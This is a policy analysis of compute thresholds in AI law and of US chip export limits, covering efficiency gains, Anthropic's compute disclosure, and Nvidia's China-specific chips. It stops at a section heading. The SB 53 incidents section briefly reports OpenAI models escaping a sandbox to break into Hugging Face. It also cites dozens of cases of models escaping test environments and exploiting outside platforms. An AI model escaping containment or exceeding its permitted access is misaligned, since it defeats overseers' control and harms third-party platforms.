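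Counting the compute used for synthetic data is partly a problem of definition. Epoch AI and its co-authors estimated that generating such data for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, took compute equal to about a quarter of its pre-training budget, though they called phi-4 a relatively extreme case. The EU counts this compute and President Biden's order did not, so the same model could have had two different official totals. Developers also use models to grade and filter human-written text, or to build practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes. The Chinese model Kimi K2 was trained in such environments. The European Commission's general rule is broad enough to cover much of this, but its specific instructions concern generating data.

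The Commission's total leaves out the computation used to train reward models, which are separate models that score another model's answers during training. Better scoring produces a better model, and a developer may generate millions of answers to train a reward model. OpenAI researchers partly credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

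The remaining gains come after training. OpenAI's o3 model did substantially better with tools than without them, and Anthropic's Claude Code makes a model much more useful to programmers by connecting it to files, databases and other software. Neither improvement requires more training compute. *Beyond Training* draws on earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos to list four ways a developer can obtain frontier capabilities below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more inference. The European guidelines at least partly cover the first three, because they count a developer's own fine-tuning and the compute behind any weights it reuses, but using more inference does not add to the total.

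Regulators could count some of the missing computation by widening the definition of training compute, for example to include reward models. They cannot do the same for inference and tools, because nobody knows before training how customers will use the model. Even with a complete total, regulators would not know how to weight each kind of computation, because researchers still know little about how much each contributes to capability or how the kinds interact.

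### Lobbying over the count

While the Commission was preparing its guidelines, companies tried to influence how training compute would be counted. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, proposes excluding computation spent on synthetic data from the total and raising the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26. The paper names no author, but its register entry, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), shows that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent it to the economics ministry on 23 June 2025.

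Microsoft argued that developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset in the final training material, and that they cannot isolate the compute behind the part they do use. The Commission's rule about the 100 samples removes much of this difficulty, because developers count the compute for everything they generated. They still need some judgement to distinguish rejected samples, which count, from failed experiments in generating data, which do not.

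The company had relied on synthetic data for phi-4, so it had an obvious interest in a lower count, but its requests were not unusual. Erben and colleagues also wanted to leave out most synthetic data and raise the threshold to 10^26, because they feared that regulators would have too many models to examine. They forecast that between 25 and 2,007 models would have passed 10^25 by dates between August 2025 and August 2026. CSIS counted about eighteen in May 2026, which is below that range. This is probably an undercount, but it weakens the case for raising the threshold to reduce regulators' workload.

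Microsoft also objected to adding a modifier's compute to that of the original model. It pointed out that a small company could then push a model over 10^25 with a trivial change, and might skip a minor safety improvement to stay under the threshold. The final one-third test compares the two amounts instead of adding them. Microsoft got much less on its other two requests. Private synthetic data counts, and the threshold is still 10^25.

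Other critics objected to relying on compute at all. BSA (2025), a software industry association, complained that a "rigid, compute-based threshold" could misidentify which companies the law covers. Researchers at FIZ Karlsruhe, a German research institute, argued that training compute alone is a weak measure of a model's risks or capabilities and that developers could undermine it in various ways. Microsoft preferred capability tests but accepted compute for the time being because it considered data volume and investment size worse proxies.

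### Picking out the largest developers

Like Heim and Koessler, Erben and colleagues treat the count as a first filter, which they would use to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The Epoch AI and DeepMind writers see a similar role for it because they expect frontier capabilities to keep coming from the developers that spend the most on compute.

An imperfect count can still rank developers correctly if its errors are similar across companies. If every large developer's total leaves out a third of the relevant work, the ranking stays the same, but it changes if one company uses much of its compute for pre-training while another relies on distillation and reward models. According to the same 2025 analysis, compute may become a worse guide even to which models are at the frontier as the counted share of the work shrinks.

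Counting training compute identifies developers more reliably than it identifies models. A company that distils a strong small model from its own large one still had to train the large one, and that run is hard to miss. But the small model may fall below the threshold and reach many more users. The Epoch AI and DeepMind writers therefore suggest that governments also consider regulating organisations, as the Carnegie Endowment proposed, because it then matters less which model a computation belongs to.

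## How efficiency gains wear down a fixed compute threshold

Even if regulators could count training compute perfectly, a fixed threshold would become a worse guide to a model's capabilities over time, because better data, model designs and training methods let developers build more capable models with the same number of operations. Developers' budgets are also growing, which pushes more models over the threshold. A regulator can end up with too many models to examine and still miss dangerous ones below it.

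### Effective compute

Researchers compare training runs from different years by their effective compute, the compute needed to reach the same performance with the algorithms of a reference date. If a developer in 2026 uses 10^25 FLOP to train a model that would have taken 10^26 FLOP with 2023 methods, the run's effective compute is 10^26 FLOP in 2023 terms.

The simplest description of this progress is exponential decay. Let h be the number of months in which the compute needed for a given capability halves. A capability that needed T operations when legislators set the threshold will need, t months later,

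T × 2^(−t/h).

President Biden's order set its threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023, 38 months before December 2026. If the halving time h is eight months, the compute needed halves 4.75 times in that period, falling by a factor of about 27. Developers would now need only 3.7 × 10^24 operations to achieve what would have taken 10^26 when Biden signed the order. This estimate depends heavily on h.

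| Halving time (h) | Compute needed in December 2026 for what took 10^26 in October 2023 | Effective compute of a 10^26 run today, in 2023 terms | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.2 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^28 | 17 months |
| 8 months | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^27 | 27 months |
| 14 months | 1.5 × 10^25 | 6.6 × 10^26 | 47 months |

If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 14 months, lowering the threshold to 10^25, as California's AB 1 would, slightly more than offsets the 38 months of efficiency gains. If it halves every eight months, the change offsets only 27 of those months, and the new threshold would still exempt models that Biden's order would have covered in 2023.

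### Estimates of the halving time

The three values of h come from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues collected more than 200 language model results on standard text-prediction tests from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a formula relating each model's error to its size, training data and release year. Where a newer model made smaller errors than its size and data could explain, they attributed the difference to better algorithms. Their central estimate was that the compute needed for a given level of error halved every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

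This historical estimate concerns errors in predicting text and covers only the period before developers began training models to reason at scale. It also can't show whether the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill, such as finding software vulnerabilities, fell at the same rate.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues tried to find where the gains had come from. The earlier estimate implied that training had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period and could explain less than a tenfold gain. From the literature, they estimated that innovations they had not tested added less than another tenfold, for a total gain of less than 100-fold.

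Most of the missing gain appeared when the team compared two designs, the LSTM and the transformer, at several sizes. The transformer, the basis of nearly all current language models, replaced the older LSTM in the late 2010s, and its advantage grew with compute. By extrapolating to large models, the team could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

For people with little compute, then, the compute needed for training has fallen much more slowly than the eight-month figure suggests, and they may take longer to obtain dangerous capabilities. The finding is also a reason to doubt the figure for recent years, because developers had switched to the transformer long before October 2023 and could not make that gain again. Unless newer methods have brought similar gains, the 2023 threshold has eroded more slowly than the historical average implies.

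Newer methods may well have been that valuable. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over the two years to late 2025 as over the two years before, and that the acceleration began around April 2024. It also found that since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the leading score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. Neither rate can be converted into a halving time, because developers were also using more compute.

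Two models from early 2025 illustrate how much efficiency can differ between developers. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 137.2 on the index and the March version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 136.5, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-4.5 is one of the three models that CSIS counted above 10^26 FLOP. DeepSeek reported that its model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI therefore used at least 30 times as much compute for about the same score. GPT-4.5 may have strengths that the index misses, and its compute is an outside estimate. Still, the California and European thresholds both fall between two models with nearly the same score.

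### Most of the year's Claude models were below 10^26

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. The fullest account is a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Many took far less, according to another Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

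McCandlish acknowledged that publishing such figures would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage, but thought the matter had become too important for secrecy. People outside the company had generally overestimated how much compute it used. He attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, and expected progress to speed up as AI systems take over more of the algorithm research, even if training runs do not grow much. He still considered compute an essential input, but thought regulators should also look at what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

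The disclosure is the best evidence so far that a 10^26 threshold misses frontier models, since it comes from a company with access to the true figures. But McCandlish gave no figure for any individual model, and "most" would still be accurate if the strongest ones were above the threshold.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification from McCandlish that the figures include post-training, so a dispute over what counts as training would not explain why the totals are low. Replying to the post, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from public clues, guessed that Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 were above 10^26 FLOP, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below. He had previously put the Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After the disclosure, he also cut his estimate of the hardware used from the equivalent of about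 50,000 H100 chips to about 25,000.

Nesov's comment contains one of the few estimates of efficiency gains for 2026. He thinks methods that became available during the year may have tripled effective compute. If so, and if Anthropic needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train Fable 5.0, it could now train an equally good model with about 10^26. A threefold gain in a year would mean that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 7.6 months, close to the historical eight. These are guesses from published curves of training error and deserve little weight.

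The original post was mainly about international agreements that depend on monitoring computing clusters. One such proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that governments were monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models take less compute than Plan A's designers thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters may become dangerous sooner. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. By his figures, a developer would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5.0, and more to match its successor.

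If training either Fable or Mythos took more than 10^26 FLOP, that one run is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under SB 53, and its company-wide safety framework is compulsory. But the law requires a published report only for new models above the threshold. According to McCandlish, most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 were below it.

### Incidents that SB 53 did not cover

McCandlish also blamed the compute threshold for a gap in incident reporting, arguing that the Hugging Face break-in had escaped regulation because the law relied on 10^26 alone. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, California's law did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Mission Local reported that the state considered it below SB 53's reporting threshold.

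"Threshold" is ambiguous here because SB 53's narrow definition of a critical incident could have exempted the break-in regardless of how much compute the responsible models had used. McCandlish might be right that they were below 10^26 operations, but he also said that Anthropic has no access to other developers' training figures.

A state review published on 18 November 2026 recommended changing the reporting rules to cover more kinds of incident. It also recommended that companies develop verified procedures for containing a model and shutting it down. The state would be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Governor Newsom had commissioned the review by executive order, and California's Government Operations Agency prepared it in consultation with four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework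 is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), refers to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

The review also proposes that California set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, instead of letting the companies set their own. Developers would have to accept independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could limit the use of AI to design its own successors without human input. The review thus relies much less on the size of a training run than SB 53 does. Mowshowitz notes that AB 1 and its companion bill carry out the recommendations and in places go beyond them.

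### More models above a fixed line

Better algorithms make a fixed threshold too lenient, but bigger budgets also make it cover more models. If the compute used to train frontier models keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, a run that is the world's largest one year will be ordinary a few years later.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would pass the European and American thresholds. They started with the total compute available for AI, whose growth one published analysis put at 3.4-fold a year. Training compute had historically grown 6.3-fold a year. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, which produced annual growth of about 4.1-fold. They then assumed that developers would spend 40 per cent of the total on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to experiments,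 inference and other uses.

Kumar and Manning next divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In records of 296 models from 2017 to 2023, most of the compute consistently went to the few largest. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90 per cent, and those in the next tenfold range used less than 9 per cent. They varied the largest run's share of each year's training compute between 5 and 50 per cent, filled each size range with models until its share ran out, and repeated the simulation many times.

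| Threshold | Models above it by the end of 2028, median | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The number of new models above each threshold grows every year. Once the largest training run is far above a fixed threshold, the runs of well-funded developers just behind the leader exceed it too.

Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run. They forecast that it would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 6 to 35, which is steady enough that a regulator could plan its staffing around it. But the moving threshold makes erosion worse. If the largest run grows fourfold in a year while algorithms cut the compute needed for some capability by a factor of 2.8, a model exactly at the threshold can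 have an equally capable successor a year later that uses only about one eleventh of the new threshold.

The forecast has errors in both directions. It probably misses some smaller models because its database includes only notable ones. It counts models released only in China, which European and American rules would not cover, and leaves out models that other companies have modified, which those rules might cover. It also assumes that developers will keep dividing their compute between large and small runs as they did before 2024.

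The present count is too uncertain to test the forecast. Epoch AI estimates cited by Kumar and Manning put the number of publicly available models in April 2025 at two above 10^26 and about 30 above 10^25. Thirteen months later, CSIS, also using Epoch AI data, counted three above 10^26 and about eighteen above 10^25. A cumulative total can't fall, so the two counts must differ in which models they include or how much compute they attribute to them.

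To reach the median forecast of 81 by the end of 2028, the number above 10^26 would have to double about every six and a half months from 3 in May 2026. That is slightly slower than the growth Kumar and Manning expected in total compute, so their forecast could still be right despite the low number in 2026. The Anthropic disclosure is a better reason to expect fewer than 81, because if other companies also find that they can advance the frontier with runs below 10^26, some of the compute in the forecast will go to experiments and inference instead.

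### Why efficiency also helps the largest developers

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown argue against inferring from the decay formula that small developers will soon catch up with large ones. They distinguish an access effect, which lets more developers afford a given level of performance, from a performance effect, which lets every developer, including large ones, get more from the compute it already has.

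If a leader has 10^26 FLOP and a follower has 10^24, and both become ten times more efficient, the leader still has 100 times as much effective compute. The follower can now do what once took 10^25 FLOP, but the leader can do things that nobody could do before. New capabilities, including dangerous ones, should therefore still appear first at the companies that invest most in compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown want those companies to evaluate their models for new risks and share what they learn. They also want governments to prepare defences before the capabilities spread.

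This supports the Transformer article's argument that thresholds can catch the first model with a new ability, though not later models that need less compute. Gundlach and colleagues' results strengthen the argument as it applies to leading developers, since some efficiency gains are larger at greater scale and so favour whoever has the most compute.

The argument is weaker when companies keep their discoveries secret. A developer with unusually good algorithms can then overtake competitors that spend more on compute. Anthropic's account of its own models suggests that it may have done this. A regulator that ranked companies by training compute alone would underrate such a developer.

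### Sacks and Anthropic on 10^25

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described the 10^26 threshold as a starting point. IT之家 reports that since June 2026 the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for models from large developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has been the most prominent opponent of the lower threshold. In October, in a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St., he conceded that some ideas in Anthropic's draft bill "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies".

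Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had appealed for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks argued that 10^25 FLOP is about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models. In his view, the law would impose the costs of frontier regulation on companies with much weaker systems. Large laboratories would gain an advantage because they could absorb those costs more easily than small firms and independent developers.

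McCandlish's disclosure four days later undermined the figure of 100. If several frontier Claude models took less than 10^26 operations to train, they exceed the proposed threshold by less than a factor of ten. Sacks may be right about the largest models from other companies, but a threshold near 10^27 would exempt most of the Claude models released in 2026.

McCandlish also responded to the suggestion that Anthropic would benefit, saying the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers. The reason he gave was that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors and so has more strong models between 10^25 and 10^26. He considered this greater effect on Anthropic reasonable.

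This does not fully answer Sacks, because Anthropic could have more models to evaluate than a start-up and still pay for the work much more easily. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, which a well-funded young company can afford. Kumar and Manning mention Mistral and Inflection among the relative newcomers that have trained models at the largest scales, and they expect more to follow.

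Whether such companies would face serious costs depends on the second condition a law attaches to the compute threshold. With SB 53, California's legislators had already responded to opponents' concerns by raising the revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. If they lowered the compute figure but kept the revenue test, a start-up with a 10^25 model would not need a safety framework. AB 1's spending test would likewise exempt a company that had paid for one $7 million run and little else.

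A condition of this kind makes Sacks's objection much weaker than it would be against a law that relied on the 10^25 threshold alone, although small companies with dangerous models would still escape the heavier duties. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to change SB 53's definitions, including that of a frontier model, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

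## Chip export limits written on chip specifications

The United States also restricts Chinese AI by limiting which chips developers can buy, and it sets most of these limits using figures from a chip's specification sheet. There is no public evidence that a developer has sized a model to fit a training threshold, but Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has openly designed products to fit the chip limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, has responded by changing what it measures.

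### Performance, interconnect speed and density

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed, so TPP stays about the same and a designer gains little by quoting speed at low precision. If TPP differs between precisions, the highest value counts.

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. This is above 4,800, the main US limit since 2022. The H20, which Nvidia later designed for China, performs 148 trillion, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. This is just below 2,400, where a lighter set of controls can begin.

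Interconnect speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Developers split large training runs across thousands of chips that constantly share intermediate results, so slow connections leave the chips idle until data arrives.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes it as a proxy for how advanced a chip is, since newer designs and factories fit more computation into the same space. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of about 6.0, compared with about 2.9 for the H20.

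| Date | What the US limited | What it left free | Main products for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | TPP and interconnect speed, in combination | Any TPP, if the interconnect was slow enough | A800, H800 |
| October 2023 | TPP and performance density | Interconnect speed, memory bandwidth | H20 |
| April 2025 | The H20, and chips matching its memory or interconnect bandwidth | Weaker chips | H20 sales stopped |
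| July 2025 | The same, but officials promised to approve H20 licences | As before | H20, in small numbers |
| January 2026 | TPP and memory bandwidth, as conditions for a possible licence | Interconnect speed and density, for chips that meet the conditions | H200 |
| November 2026 | Total TPP that data centres provide to Chinese companies | Limits on individual chips unchanged | Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200's product family |

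### Two rules and the chips that fitted them

The October 2022 rule required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse, for chips with both a TPP of at least 4,800 and an interconnect speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia needed to get below only one of these limits, so it cut the interconnect speed to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the slower versions of its A100 and H100 as the A800 and H800. The H800 kept the H100's TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the rule's TPP limit.

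BIS concluded that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped interconnect speed as a test. A data-centre chip now needed a full licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. The second test was meant to stop buyers from combining many small, modern chips to match the power of restricted ones. CSET points out that a TPP limit of 1,600 without a density test would also have caught discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming chips.

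BIS also created a middle tier of chips. Exporters had to notify BIS before shipping these to China, and BIS could still refuse. The tier covered data-centre chips with a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to 5.92, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 to 5.92. The H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, fell just outside both ranges. Nvidia made it from the same large piece of silicon as the H100, with much of the computing hardware switched off. Disabling hardware lowers TPP without reducing the chip's area, so it lowers density too.

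Chip limits can also become too broad, much as a fixed training threshold catches more models when budgets grow. To keep the new controls from covering more and more consumer products, BIS exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres, unless their TPP reached 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card was already above that figure, and the company soon released a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D.

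### The H20's memory

The H20 was a poor training chip by the measure that BIS had limited, because its TPP was less than a sixth of the H100's. But it could read 4,000 gigabytes per second from its memory, compared with about 3,350 for the main version of the H100, and neither the 2022 nor the 2023 rule limited memory bandwidth.

Memory bandwidth matters most when a language model generates text, because it produces one token at a time and the chip has to read the weights from memory for each token. If the weights occupy 70 gigabytes and reading them is the only bottleneck, an H100 can produce 3,350 ÷ 70, or about 48 tokens per second for one user. An H20 can produce about 57, nearly a fifth more, even though it has less than a sixth of the H100's processing performance.

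The H20's advantage in memory bandwidth shrinks when a company serves many users at once, because the chip can use each reading of the model's weights for many answers. Processing speed then matters more. Long outputs bring back some of the memory bottleneck, since the chip must also keep rereading separate working data for each user. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they reach an answer, so they make heavy use of the H20's memory bandwidth.

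This is measurement drift. BIS chose its 2023 measures to restrict the training of large models, but a year later developers began to get much of their improvement from reasoning models. TPP was still a reasonably good measure of training speed, but it had become a worse guide to a chip's overall usefulness for AI.

The government partly corrected this in April 2025, when it told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip matching its memory or interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in that quarter before the change and took a charge of $4.5 billion, mainly for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. In July, after Nvidia lobbied, officials said they would grant the licences. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. Sales barely recovered, because Beijing discouraged Chinese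 companies from buying the chip.

### The H200 and the rules of 2026

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in return for a 25 per cent fee, according to JD Supra. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100 and more memory. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*, a forum post, calls the H200 six times more powerful than the H20. It has about 6.7 times the H20's total processing performance (TPP) but only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth, so the decision gave Chinese buyers a much larger improvement for training models than for running them.

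In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* calculates a TPP of 15,832 for the H200 and 20,800 for the MI325X. The MI325X is only 1 per cent below the limit, but BIS named both chips in the rule, so it probably set the limit to fit the chip.

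The January rule makes it difficult to sell China another chip like the A800. To qualify for the more lenient review, a chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, which excludes new designs made only for China. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment to confirm the specifications. Total shipments of a product to China also may not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.

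A company that meets these conditions can only apply for a licence, and officials decide whether to grant it. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (November 2026), Nvidia and AMD had sought permission to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. The approved customers included Alibaba and Tencent, both on an official US list of Chinese military companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, relays a report that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pushed his staff to approve H200 sales, sometimes over other agencies' objections.

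Far fewer chips arrived than the US had approved. The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and are marked "Approved, not shipped" in the records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China also required import licences, and it let the first deliveries through in August. Each buyer reportedly had a US allowance of up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

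Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed products from its Hopper family, which includes the H200, in a single quarter. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that by mid-November Nvidia had stopped shipping these products and left further sales out of its forecast.

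The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply chips to data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP in total (about 760 H200s) to companies based in China. It also extends the general licence requirement to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. None of the changes listed in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) alters the limits for individual chips, so the January policy still governs direct sales to China. The new rule targets rented access, which, like smuggling, lets Chinese developers use chips they cannot legally import.

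### What DeepSeek did with the H800

The best-known test of the 2022 limits is DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported training it on 2,048 H800 chips in 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the training would cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments. The model's performance was close to that of leading American models, and many commentators concluded that the export controls had failed.

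DeepSeek's engineers did have to work around the slower interconnect. They reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data, wrote software to overlap communication with calculation, and restricted how many servers could handle each token. The training run used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what the chips could have performed at their peak 16-bit speed, which is within the normal range for language models. That figure somewhat overstates how fully the chips were used, because DeepSeek did much of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic.

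DeepSeek-V3 is therefore good evidence against the 2022 rule, because skilled engineers could largely overcome the handicap the rule imposed on Chinese developers. It is weak evidence about the 2023 revision, because it was trained on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until BIS tightened the limits in October 2023. Repeating the training run on H20s in the same 57 days, at the same utilisation, would have taken about 13,700 chips, and a run of 10^26 FLOP under the same conditions would have taken more than 400,000.

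DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, because a company that can train one efficient model on 2,048 chips may still lack the chips to run many experiments or train a much larger successor.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The United States still has much more AI computing power than China. In Epoch AI's data on large AI computing clusters, American clusters had about three-quarters of total performance in early 2025 and Chinese ones about 15 per cent. The data cover only a fraction of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners disclose less than they used to, so the true ratio could be quite different.

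Chinese chip production has been too small to close such a gap quickly. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. His bureau later approved more than four times as many American chips for China. Domestic suppliers have since gained market share, and James describes them as dominating the Chinese market by August 2026. But when there are few imports, a large market share does not necessarily mean that supply is plentiful.

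Chinese developers have continued to describe a shortage of computing power. In December 2025 DeepSeek attributed gaps in its V3.2 model's general knowledge partly to having used less training compute than leading proprietary models. The following month Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote far more to research on its next generation. Developers have reasons to exaggerate, such as excusing weaker results or encouraging Washington to relax the controls. But published benchmark scores hardly reveal the problem Lin described, because they don't cover experiments that a team lacked the computing power to run.

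The gap in capabilities is smaller than the gap in compute. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Some of this lag would probably exist without export controls, since American companies began with more money and experience. The controls may also have kept the lag from narrowing, but no one can observe how China would have done without them.

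### Failure or costly delay

The redesigned chips could be read as evidence that specification limits do not work. BIS took a year to close the gap that had allowed Nvidia to sell the A800 and H800, and Nvidia had the H20 ready soon after the next rule. Nvidia knew which figures the rules limited and which they did not, while BIS had to guess which would matter for future models. The limits also gave Chinese customers a reason to support domestic suppliers. BIS acknowledged this risk in its 2023 reply to a public comment that the controls might give Chinese companies an opening.

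However, a chip can comply with a limit and still be much worse. For training, the H20 offered only about 15 per cent of the H800's processing performance, and a buyer who made up the difference with more chips also had to pay for the extra space, power and networking. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, they offset this 6.7-fold handicap in about 22 months. But American developers gain from the same progress, so developers using the H20 would still lag behind them.

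The first reading is more convincing for the 2022 rule and for running models on the H20, and the second for training under the 2023 limits. Neither fits the period after July 2025 very well, because Washington permitted stronger chips and Beijing restricted imports. A single buyer's reported allowance of 100,000 H200s, which Nvidia did not need to redesign, could perform 10^26 FLOP in about a month if used together at 40 per cent utilisation.

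## Smuggling, foreign subsidiaries and rented access to restricted chips

Specification limits control which chips Nvidia may sell directly to Chinese customers. Chinese developers also get restricted chips from smugglers, buy them through subsidiaries abroad, or rent time on chips in foreign data centres. Smuggling violates the export controls outright. Buying through a subsidiary has required a US licence since 2023, though the government left this in doubt for a year. Renting was generally lawful until November 2026, when BIS brought the larger arrangements under its licensing rules.

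### Purchases by subsidiaries and affiliates

In November 2023 BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips going to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips were bound for a subsidiary in a country such as Singapore. The policy analyst Gregory Allen testified to Congress that Chinese firms' subsidiaries abroad cannot legally buy an H100.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips that the outgoing Biden administration had issued. This left exporters unsure whether the older licence requirement for subsidiaries had lapsed too. On 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences because that requirement predated the Diffusion Rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5* (2026) summarises the guidance. D:5 is the US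 list of countries under an arms embargo, which includes China.

In September 2025 BIS published a separate measure, the affiliates rule, which extends the restrictions on companies on US restricted lists to any business at least half owned by such companies. BIS suspended the rule that November for a year, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the delay to the trade truce between the United States and China. The suspension probably matters little for the most advanced chips, since a majority-owned subsidiary of a Chinese company usually needs a licence for them anyway, but it matters more for other restricted goods.

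Neither measure deals well with Chinese-owned companies inside the United States. A domestic sale is not normally an export, so the licence requirement applies only if the chips later leave the country. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found some of these companies had leased or sold advanced chips to businesses in Southeast Asia.

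### Rented computing

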